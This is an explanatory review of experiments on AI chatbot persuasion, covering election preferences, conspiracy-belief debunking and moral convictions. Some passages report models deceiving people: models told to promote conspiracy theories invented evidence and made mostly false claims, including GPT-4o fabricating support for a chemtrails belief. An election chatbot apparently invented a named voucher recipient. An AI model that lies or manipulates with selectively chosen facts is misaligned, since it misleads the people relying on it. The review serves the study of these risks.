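If people resist persuasion because they fear losing standing in their group, that resistance is difficult to test with chatbots, because an anonymous online chat has no audience. A participant can move a slider from 80 to 60 without her friends knowing. Experiments will therefore understate this kind of resistance, and opinions that shifted in private may shift back in company. But if people protect their group's beliefs out of habit, even when nobody is watching, experiments should reveal that resistance.

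On that second reading, AI should mostly fail to change partisan commitments. Models persuade largely by supplying facts, and partisans would discount the unwelcome ones. Stories and personal rapport should work better than evidence, and a chatbot should hardly move a supporter of Donald Trump towards Kamala Harris.

### Evidence that partisans listen

Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) reaches a very different conclusion, based on a large set of survey experiments. When people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same information, both sides usually shift their views slightly in the direction it supports, and by similar amounts. They end up about as far apart as they began, which can look like stubbornness even though both have moved.

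Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether party loyalty stops arguments from persuading people. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, they showed 4,531 American partisans arguments on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position influenced people, often more than the argument did. But the argument had about the same effect whether or not people knew the leader disagreed with it.

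Suppose an argument raises Anna's support for a policy by 4 points, and learning that her party's leader opposes it lowers her support by 6. She ends up 2 points lower, but without the argument she would have fallen by the full 6. An observer who saw only the net change might wrongly conclude that she ignored the argument. On this evidence, party loyalty shifts people's opinions without stopping them from responding to opposing arguments. A chatbot could therefore persuade a partisan and still have its effect outweighed when a party leader takes the opposite position.

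### Why a fair-minded person can look biased

Partisans often disagree about how good a piece of evidence is, and researchers have taken this as a sign of motivated reasoning. But two people who care only about the truth can also disagree in this way.

Suppose Anna thinks it 80 per cent likely that the charge cuts traffic, and Carla, the taxi driver, thinks it 20 per cent likely. Both assume that half of all traffic studies are sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. A new study then reports that the charge cuts traffic. If both follow Bayes' rule, their beliefs change like this:

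| Belief | Anna | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| The charge cuts traffic, before the study | 80% | 20% |
| The charge cuts traffic, after the study | 92% | 43% |
| The study is sound | 62% | 29% |

Carla now thinks the study is probably worthless because it reported something she had good reason to doubt. Someone who asked only about the study's quality would suspect her of bias. Yet she moved 23 points towards its conclusion, more than Anna, who moved 12.

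The handgun experiment has a similar weakness. A person who already believes that a ban cuts crime has good reason, whatever their party, to double-check a table that seems to show otherwise. To separate the effect of loyalty from that of prior belief, researchers have to vary loyalty at random without changing prior belief. Tappin and colleagues came close to this by varying what people knew about their leader's position.

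### Chatbots in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion on a highly partisan choice, the 2024 US presidential vote. In late August and early September 2024, they recruited 2,306 Americans: 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump) and said how likely they were to vote and for whom. Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, while the other half picked the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate. After explaining their views in writing, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that had access to their answers and could search the web. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for Harris or Trump.

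Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers described it as neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. Participants therefore had little reason to discount what it wrote. A warning that the model was biased might have changed that. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which does not match the study's own materials.

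The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the chatbots backed Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they backed Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. A smaller experiment with 501 people was about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The three election experiments had no neutral control group. Their main result is the gap between people who talked with one side's chatbot and people who talked with the other's, so a gap of 10 points means roughly 5 points of persuasion in each direction. Half of each gap is the figure to compare with the average of 9.4 points in the levers study, which had a control group.

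| Vote | People compared | Gap between opposing chatbots (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Psychedelics, people who began between 20 and 80 | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

The Canadian and Polish rows include only people who talked with the standard chatbot. Some of the 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish participants talked instead with versions whose methods were restricted.

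Chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a university news report on the study, likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris, and likely Harris voters shifted 1.51 points towards Trump. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* gives the shift among Harris voters as more than two points. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Supporters had less room to move, since many participants began at 0 or 100 on the scale.

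The researchers compared people near the ends of the scale on psychedelics with a control group. Strong opponents, who began below 20, ended 14.8 points more favourable after a chatbot argued for the measure. Strong supporters, who began above 80, ended 5.6 points less favourable after one argued against it. Views on drug legalisation in general also shifted, by about half as much or a little more, but views on cannabis did not. People seem to have revised their views of what they had discussed, since a general wish to please the chatbot would probably have changed their answers on cannabis too.

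Much of the chatbots' effect depended on facts. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and reasoning, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The restricted chatbots relied on stories, rapport and enthusiasm, the methods one would recommend based on identity-protective cognition. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may weaken a model in general, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret, but these methods clearly did not persuade partisans better than evidence did.

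The evidence did not have to be accurate to persuade people. Chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, but this did not make them more persuasive.

In the published correspondence with the journal's referees on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier title of the paper, the team calls its results "starkly inconsistent" with theories of politically motivated reasoning. That description fits the strong version, in which partisans reject unwelcome facts, but the results are compatible with a milder version in which loyalty only weakens the effect of those facts. If loyalty cuts the effect by three quarters, a chatbot that would otherwise move Trump supporters by 16 points would move them by 4, which is about what happened. The experiments cannot rule this out because they did not vary loyalty.

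### Votes, turnout and feelings about the parties

A shift from 95 to 91 on a preference scale may change nobody's vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The next table gives the percentage-point difference between the share who chose a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot and the share who did after talking with the rival's.

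| Election | Left-leaning or centrist candidate | Right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris: 3.1 | Trump: 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney: 8.4 | Poilievre: 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | Trzaskowski: 9.5 | Nawrocki: 6.3 |
| Poland, runoff | Trzaskowski: 11.4 | Nawrocki: 13.3 |

So the effects went beyond people softening an extreme rating. But participants were only stating their intentions, and the team explained the experiment to them before election day to avoid influencing real votes.

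The American chatbots were also meant to make their candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the rival's less likely. Supporters who talked with their own candidate's chatbot rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher than supporters who talked with the rival's. The difference was 4 to 5 points among people who had not already put their chance at 100 per cent. Attempts to discourage opponents had no detectable effect. In Canada the chatbots did not raise turnout intentions overall, and in Poland they did so only for Trzaskowski's supporters.

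Feelings about the groups behind the candidates changed less than preferences between the candidates. In the United States, people felt equally warm towards Democrats whichever of the two chatbots they talked to (a difference of 0.0 points), and almost equally warm towards Republicans (0.3). In Canada, the differences were 2.2 points for the Liberals and 3.9 for the Conservatives. Polish participants rated each candidate's voters, with differences of 5.1 and 4.5 points. Preferences in Canada and Poland moved roughly two to five times as far as group feelings. If the highest of those ratios also held in the United States, the chatbots would have changed party feelings there by only 0.6 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

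These results suggest that a party supporter can be open to persuasion about a candidate while staying attached to the party. Anna might decide that the rival candidate has a better transport plan, and even vote for them once, without changing her friends, her dislikes or her sense of which side she is on. She could then return to her party at the next election.

### What remained after a month

In the American experiment, 1,936 participants (84 per cent) answered again, on average 41 days later. Lin and colleagues estimated that 34 per cent of the shift measured straight after the chat remained. The estimate was 25 per cent when they assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their first rating.

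This method can overstate how much of the change lasted. Suppose Anna's hand slips and she first rates a candidate 60 when she means 70. She answers 70 after the chat and 70 six weeks later. The analysis records a ten-point change that lasted completely, although the chatbot did not change her opinion. The researchers adjusted for the first rating, but that only partly solves the problem. If every answer were a stable opinion plus fresh noise, the method would find nearly 50 per cent persistence for a chatbot with no effect. The team's simulations do not reveal this because the team assumed that the first two ratings were free of noise. The real distortion is probably smaller, since the first two answers were only minutes apart.

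Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this problem. The gap between them was 26 per cent of its original size, or about three quarters of a point, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. But the share intending to vote for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points higher among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 5.5. The corresponding difference for Trump was zero. Some persuasion may well have lasted, but the evidence is much weaker than "a third remained" suggests.

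### Why Americans moved least

The chatbots moved Canadians and Poles more than three times as far as Americans, and moved Massachusetts voters further still on psychedelics. Part of this difference comes from the design of the experiments. Half of the American conversations were about personal qualities, which worked less well than policy, with a gap of about 2.0 points for character and 3.8 for policy. All the Canadian and Polish conversations were about policy. The American chatbots were also told to discourage opponents from voting while trying to win them over, an instruction the researchers dropped before the Canadian experiment because they suspected it had muddled the message. The psychedelics row in the first table leaves out people near the ends of the scale, but even strong opponents of legalisation moved nearly four times as far as Trump supporters.

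Identity could explain the order of these effects, but the Canadian result fits poorly. American presidential elections are contests between two hostile parties, while the psychedelics measure had no party label on the ballot. After the conversations, about 90 per cent of the American sample intended to vote for one of the two main candidates, compared with about 80 per cent in Canada and 52 per cent in the first round in Poland. If attachment to a side made people harder to persuade, Canadians should have moved much less than Poles, but they moved equally far. However, intending to vote for a main candidate is a crude sign of identity, and a Canadian who votes Liberal may feel less bound to the party than an American Democrat does.

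Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. A new fact adds little for someone already well informed, as the Bayesian formula predicts. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. In their replies to the referees, the researchers also describe an unplanned analysis that found smaller effects among politically involved people. But involved people tend to be both better informed and more partisan, so either knowledge or partisanship could explain this pattern.

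If prior knowledge makes people harder to persuade, chatbots should shift preferences more when they argue for less familiar candidates. Harris had become the nominee only weeks before the American experiment, and her chatbot moved opponents further than Trump's did, which fits this prediction. In Canada, however, Carney was new to electoral politics and Poilievre had led his party since 2022, yet preferences shifted by similar amounts after conversations with Carney's chatbot (4.6 points) and Poilievre's (5.2). Neither comparison is decisive, because participants rated the two candidates on a single scale, and a chatbot arguing for a famous candidate can still tell people something new about the rival.

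Campaign saturation is the flow of advertisements, news and arguments around a voter, which can counter a chatbot's claims within hours. It usually goes together with knowledge, but knowledge is what the voter already has in mind. Protection from persuasion may depend on how many messages people receive about the particular choice. Being close to an election is not enough to protect them, because the psychedelics experiment took place in the last week before the vote and had the largest effects.

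Field experiments show that campaigns have little effect on how people vote in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, cite the same work for a realistic effect of less than one percentage point. Kalla and Broockman found effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the results immediately, but those effects faded.

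The American chatbot experiment fits that exception closely. It took place two months before the vote, the researchers measured the effect within minutes, and little of it was detectable six weeks later. The chatbots were initially more persuasive than typical advertisements (about four times as persuasive, by Waldron's account), but the experiment gives no strong reason to expect their effects to outlast those of other campaign messages. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels give no guidance. That matches the psychedelics result, but such contests also tend to be less familiar and less heavily fought, so the finding doesn't rule out any of the three explanations.

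Separating the effects of party identity and knowledge would require an experiment that varies one at a time. Researchers could choose real but obscure candidates for local office and randomly assign participants to see the candidates' party labels or not. If identity protects people from persuasion, the labels should shrink the chatbot's effect. A label also tells voters roughly what a candidate will do, so a third group should see the candidates' policies without the labels. To test knowledge, researchers could give some participants a balanced briefing before the chat. If knowledge protects people, the briefing should shrink the chatbot's effect even when nobody knows the candidates' parties.

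Campaign saturation is harder to assign. But American campaigns spend most of their advertising money in a few competitive states, so researchers could run the same chatbot conversation about the same candidates in those states and in safe ones, a year before the election and again in its last weeks. They would need to ask participants for their views again about a week after each conversation, because in a saturated campaign a chatbot might change people's minds only until other messages crowd out its arguments.

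### Does it help to address a person's identity or values?

If people resist to protect their identity, a message that lets them change their mind without betraying their side should work better. A chatbot could tell Anna that the congestion charge fits her party's traditions, or tell a conservative that it makes drivers pay their own way. This differs from answering a person's objections, although researchers often call both "personalisation".

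*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared two approaches with a generic message in two studies of controversial American issues. Some participants received AI-written arguments customised to them, and others had an interactive exchange designed to make them think the issue through. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

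Lin and colleagues obtained a similar result with partisans. In the American experiment, chatbots that responded to a person's particular concerns tended to be more persuasive, but this was only a correlation. People who were already open to persuasion may have given the chatbot more to respond to. In Poland the team tested personalisation directly by telling some chatbots to make arguments suited to voters in general. The gap between the two sides' chatbots fell by 1.6 points from 9.9, which could be due to chance. The estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 2.9, so personalisation could still matter a good deal, though it was clearly not essential. The much larger levers study also found only a small benefit.

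*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports a more favourable result for AI persuasion. AI wrote political messages to suit liberal or conservative readers, and participants rated messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive. They were also willing to donate more to politicians who used them. A person one standard deviation more liberal than another would give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used the liberal version. But people can like a message that reflects their values without changing their minds. A liberal may give more to a politician who sounds liberal because the message signals that they already agree.

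The best evidence for a less factual approach comes from human persuaders. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to voters' doors in Florida for conversations of about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect it with the experience of transgender people. Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later, longer than the effects of most political messages last. But models that used this technique, called deep canvassing, did poorly in the levers study.

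One possible reason is that the technique suits only some subjects, since attitudes towards a group depend less on facts than views on tax or transport policy do. Another is that the canvassers could talk about their own lives, whereas a model cannot vouch for the stories it tells. In the American election experiment, a chatbot arguing for Trump described a mother in Las Vegas, giving her full name, and said a school voucher had benefited her son. An automated fact-checker gave the passage 20 out of 100 for accuracy. If the model made her up, a voter moved by her story has been manipulated, even if the story suited their values.

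## Conspiracy beliefs

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people with bad intentions. Some are true, but most of those in these experiments contradict the evidence, such as the claim that the US government faked the moon landings. Chatbots have shifted belief in such theories several times as far as they shifted American voters' preferences between two candidates, even though psychologists have often treated conspiracy belief as the standard example of resistance to evidence.

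### Why psychologists expected facts to fail

Suppose a man called Leo is sure that the American government was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many psychologists would explain his belief by the needs it meets. According to research summarised in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people adopt conspiracy theories because they want certainty, security or a sense of control, or because they like to feel unusual. Leo may find a secret plan easier to live with than the thought that a few men with knives could kill thousands of people. A chatbot that refutes his evidence does not address that need. If his friends share the theory, he also has the same motive for identity-protective cognition as party supporters.

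*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025) describes a related model by Joseph Pierre, in which mistrust comes first. People lose faith in official sources, sometimes after a real betrayal, and then look elsewhere for explanations that suit their needs. A correction from the institutions they distrust will not help much.

Mistrust can also make a theory self-sealing, which means believers count the evidence against it as part of the plot. This can be logical. Suppose Leo thinks it 80 per cent likely that the government was involved, and then reads an official report that clears it. Suppose also that such a report was 95 per cent likely to appear if there was no plot, and 90 per cent likely if there was one, because the plotters would have arranged it. Bayes' rule multiplies his odds of 4 to 1 by 90/95, and his confidence falls from 80 to 79 per cent.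 To move him further, a chatbot would need evidence that plotters could not easily have arranged, such as the way steel weakens in any hot forge.

### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected a simpler reason why earlier corrections had failed. Two people may believe the same theory for quite different reasons, and a general rebuttal may not address either person's reasons. Committed believers also tend to know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. A language model can draw on information about almost any theory and respond to the exact points a person raises.

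The team ran two main experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated it 50 or more. Some then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which was given their reasons and argued against the belief. The rest discussed a neutral topic with it. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

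Among people who discussed their theory, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In both, they lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The researchers contacted those participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable return to the old belief. Even if everyone who failed to reply had gone back to their first rating, the effect would have been 12.7 points. By comparison, more than half of the effect on opinions about British policy issues had faded within a month.

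The more important people said the theory was to their worldview, the less the chatbot persuaded them. Among those who chose the highest level of importance, the effect was 5.8 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 11.4. People with little trust in institutions also moved less, as Pierre's model would predict. But Costello and colleagues found no group that the chatbot had failed to persuade when they searched for one with a machine-learning method. The estimated effects ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points.

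### The expression of concern

In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, attached an editorial expression of concern to it, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan gives two reasons. The paper and the analysis code applied the rules for including participants inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset that did not belong there. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis of the raw data and said that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

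*Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice, and no correction seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the exact figures from 2024 are provisional. Errors in the inclusion rules could shift them by changing who counts as a believer, but could not easily create a gap of 12 to 17 points between randomly assigned groups if the rules used only information from before the chat. The effect of spliced rows is harder to predict.

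New data are more reassuring than either argument. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found an effect of 13.1 points with new participants and a newer model. The two-month follow-up has less support, because the longest later follow-up on the same belief, which was about Jews, took place after about five weeks.

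### Antisemitic theories

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied theories deeply rooted in religious and ethnic prejudice. They recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six theories, including the claims that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events and that historians have exaggerated the Holocaust. One group discussed the belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a second talked with it about working from home, and a third only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

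The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat, almost exactly the figure for theories of all kinds in *Just the Facts*. It also lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the bare statement did. The statement made the researchers' disapproval clear, so it should have worked nearly as well if people had lowered their ratings mainly to look respectable.

Participants' reasons for their beliefs varied widely. Of the claims they made in support of the Great Replacement, the theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants, 60 per cent came from only one person each, so no leaflet could answer them all.

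The average rating among people who talked with the debunking chatbot fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it. About five weeks later it was 70.3, so four fifths of the fall remained. But the control group's ratings had also drifted down, as one would expect from regression to the mean, and Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49 per cent of the effect had lasted. Their method, which Lin and colleagues also used, can overstate persistence, but a direct comparison between the groups still found a lasting effect on belief.

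The conversations did not make people feel warmer towards Jews overall; the difference from the control group was about 1 point, within the range of chance. But among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, about a fifth of the sample, warmth rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. That gain alone would raise the overall average by 1.6 points, so the other participants did not become warmer. The gain may not have lasted, since the direct comparison five weeks later found no clear difference in warmth. The chatbot changed beliefs less among those who disliked Jews most and among the quarter who most strongly endorsed antisemitic theories in general.

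### Election fraud

The claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election is both a conspiracy theory and a mark of party loyalty. Before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether chatbots could weaken this belief in two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such claims. One chatbot tailored its information to the person's particular claim, and another tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The two chatbots did about equally well, so appealing to values again had no clear advantage.

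Belief fell most among the people who were firmest in denying the election result. Regression to the mean and the greater room to fall from a high rating could both produce this pattern, which seems to be the reverse of what theories of attitude strength predict. If everyone lost a fifth of their belief, a person who started at 95 would drop 19 points and a person who started at 55 would drop 11.

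The pattern does not hold generally. In *Just the Facts*, the effect did not clearly depend on how strongly people believed at the start, and for antisemitic theories it was weaker among the strongest believers. Most of the trials do support the claim that firm believers' ratings fall by about as many points as those of lukewarm believers. This is surprising if the ratings are probabilities. By Bayes' rule, evidence that takes one person from 65 to 52 per cent should take a person at 95 per cent only to 92. Equal falls would mean that the firm believers found the evidence far more convincing. It is more likely that many people who choose 95 mean only that they feel pretty sure.

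Conway's own experiment, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, seems to contradict the findings above. Fifteen people discussed election fraud with ChatGPT, and ten discussed their favourite genre of music. The median change was zero on every measure in both groups. Conway concludes that brief factual rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs that rest on mistrust, moral conviction or party identity. But those reasons can hardly explain why the median change was also zero in the music group.

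A median of zero is also compatible with the larger trials. In *Just the Facts*, 1,058 people explained their final rating after a conversation that used evidence, and 45 per cent had not lowered it. If that is the true rate, a random group of 15 would show a median change of zero or higher about one time in three. The large average effects come from a little over half of participants, some of whom lower their ratings a lot.

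### Theories only a few days old

New conspiracy theories should be the easiest to dislodge if beliefs resist because they have had years to take root. They should be harder to dislodge if chatbots succeed by supplying facts, since investigators have not yet found many. The question has some practical importance. Uko (2026) recalls in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* how the claim that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America in 2020.

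In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants discussed their conspiracy theory with a chatbot, some read a list of the known facts, and others chatted about something unrelated.

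| Belief discussed | Participants | Fall compared with an unrelated chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of the participant's choice (*Just the Facts*, second experiment) | 903 | 13.1 |
| Antisemitic theory | 1,224 | 13.1 |
| Theory about the Trump shooting | 472 | 7.0 |
| Theory about the Kirk shooting | 1,042 | 7.5 |

Belief in the new theories fell about half as much as belief in the old ones, which favours the explanation that the chatbot persuades through facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more often urged caution or asked people what would change their minds. Those methods evidently have some effect, since the conversation still beat the list of facts by 5.6 points. The comparison with older theories is rough, however. Participants in the shooting studies averaged in the mid-60s on general questions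 about a plot, while believers in the *Just the Facts* study rated their own theory at about 81, so there may have been less belief to reduce. The effect was also hardly larger after Kirk's killing, although more was known about the killer.

The conversations had limited influence on how people judged later events. Two months after the Trump study, a second gunman was found near Trump, and participants who had talked with the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk study, after an attack on a church in Michigan, found no such difference.

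### Does it matter that the debunker is a machine?

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that belief fell by similar amounts whether the 955 participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. The study tested the idea that people might accept from a computer what they would reject from a person, because they think a computer doesn't take sides.

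Chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs slightly more among people who trust AI more. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a drop in belief about 2 points larger, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust. The chatbot also worked when people knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 under the usual instructions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so a warning might still have a modest effect.

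A single message that answered the person's stated reasons had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation, so Leo seems to need an answer to his own evidence more than a patient listener.

### Arguing for a conspiracy

These results could mean that people respond to good evidence, or only that they respond to whatever a fluent chatbot presents as evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, and the researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In most of the studies, the model was allowed to lie.

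| Model | Change when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models were not consistently better at moving people towards the truth than away from it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet models that could lie promoted them roughly as well as they refuted them. People who heard the case for a theory also rated the arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard the case against it. But large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory. In the first study, 16 per cent of people in that group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7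 per cent when the model argued in favour.

After the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its original level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o invented evidence for it, then fell to 10 after the correction.

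Costello and colleagues conclude that correction more than undid the damage, which is true relative to people's starting point. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, about 6 points lower than people whom the model had first misled and then corrected. The false arguments may therefore have had some lasting effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the corrections addressed particular false claims rather than trying to refute the whole theory. The model also admitted the deception and corrected it immediately, which a real propagandist would not do.

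Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left its debunking effect almost unchanged. This was partly because the model did not argue for the theory in 15 per cent of the conversations, and often argued against it after setting out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its usual effect, mostly by selecting true statements that suggested a false conclusion. This kind of manipulation is hard to resist by checking claims, because each claim is accurate on its own.

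GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three models in that study promoted the theory in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations, and between 41 and 89 per cent of the claims they made for the theories were false. So whether an uncertain person moves toward or away from a theory depends heavily on how a company has trained its model.

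The last study also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok had argued in favour, the share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those rises was statistically clear. People may hesitate to publicly support a claim that could embarrass them, even when they privately find it more plausible. Leo's friends already believe the theory, so he might find it more embarrassing to post against it.

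### Confident believers and committed ones

Believers in these experiments were often sure of their theory without being especially attached to it. In *Just the Facts*, only 28 per cent of the people who heard evidence against their theory had called the theory very or extremely important to their beliefs or their understanding of the world. A belief rated 81 that matters little to the person who holds it is more like Ben's view of the congestion charge than Carla's.

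More committed believers seem to move less. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points for theories that people considered very important and 14.7 for the rest. It was 7.3 points among people who said that most of their friends and family shared the theory. Chance could explain either difference, and the clearest result on importance comes from the 2024 data that *Science* has flagged. Still, the estimates are all lower for more committed believers. Commitment appears to reduce the effect by roughly a third to a half, which is much less than the older theories implied.

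One explanation for the large effects is that people can be very confident because of a few specific claims that no one has ever answered in detail. Leo may have read that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. His friends either agree with him or call him a fool, and none of them knows that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. The psychologist William McGuire similarly argued that beliefs are vulnerable when people have had no practice defending them. The explanation also fits the variety of reasons that Rabb and colleagues found and the weak performance of chatbots that could not use evidence.

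But people who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their views about as much as everyone else, which does not fit so well. They may have heard only general ridicule and never a reply to their own evidence; the survey question did not distinguish between the two. Those who remembered the earlier arguments as weak changed their views somewhat less, perhaps because they had learned to expect little from the other side.

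Selection is another possible explanation, since people who take online surveys for researchers may be less suspicious than the average believer. Participants in *Just the Facts* were also better educated and less religious than Americans in general. However, they did not know when they signed up that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out. Asking people to name a conspiracy theory they found convincing may also have missed the most committed believers, who may call their belief the truth rather than a conspiracy theory. Anyone who accepts the label has already conceded that others think the belief far-fetched. The trials on antisemitism and election fraud partly avoid this problem by starting from particular claims, and the chatbots still worked. None of the trials reaches people who would refuse to talk to a chatbot, which Rabb and colleagues regard as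 a central obstacle to using one outside an experiment.

People can rate a theory as less likely to be true without giving it up. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, believers' average rating fell from about 81 to 66, still on the "true" side of the scale. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23 per cent ended below it, against 1.5 per cent in the control group. Someone in that 23 per cent might still spend their evenings on the same forum, where other members would offer new evidence for the theory and notice if they stopped agreeing. Participants reported whether friends and family shared their belief, but the experiments did not follow anyone back into a group that would punish them for dropping it.

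## Moral convictions, sacred values and religious faith

Conspiracy beliefs weakened partly because they rested on claims that a chatbot could answer, such as the claim about jet fuel and steel. Anna's rule that nobody should ever break a promise doesn't rest on such a claim, and psychologists who study such commitments have good reasons to expect ordinary persuasion to fail. Experiments with chatbots have still reported large changes in people's moral judgments within minutes, but mostly in their judgments of how imaginary strangers behave.

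### Moral conviction

Moral conviction is the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong, rather than taste or convention. Anna prefers tea to coffee and doesn't mind if others differ. She drives on the left at home and on the right in France because those are the rules. But she thinks breaking a promise is wrong in both countries, and would still think so if the law and all her friends allowed it. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, use this contrast between preferences, conventions and moral imperatives to explain why some attitudes behave differently from others.

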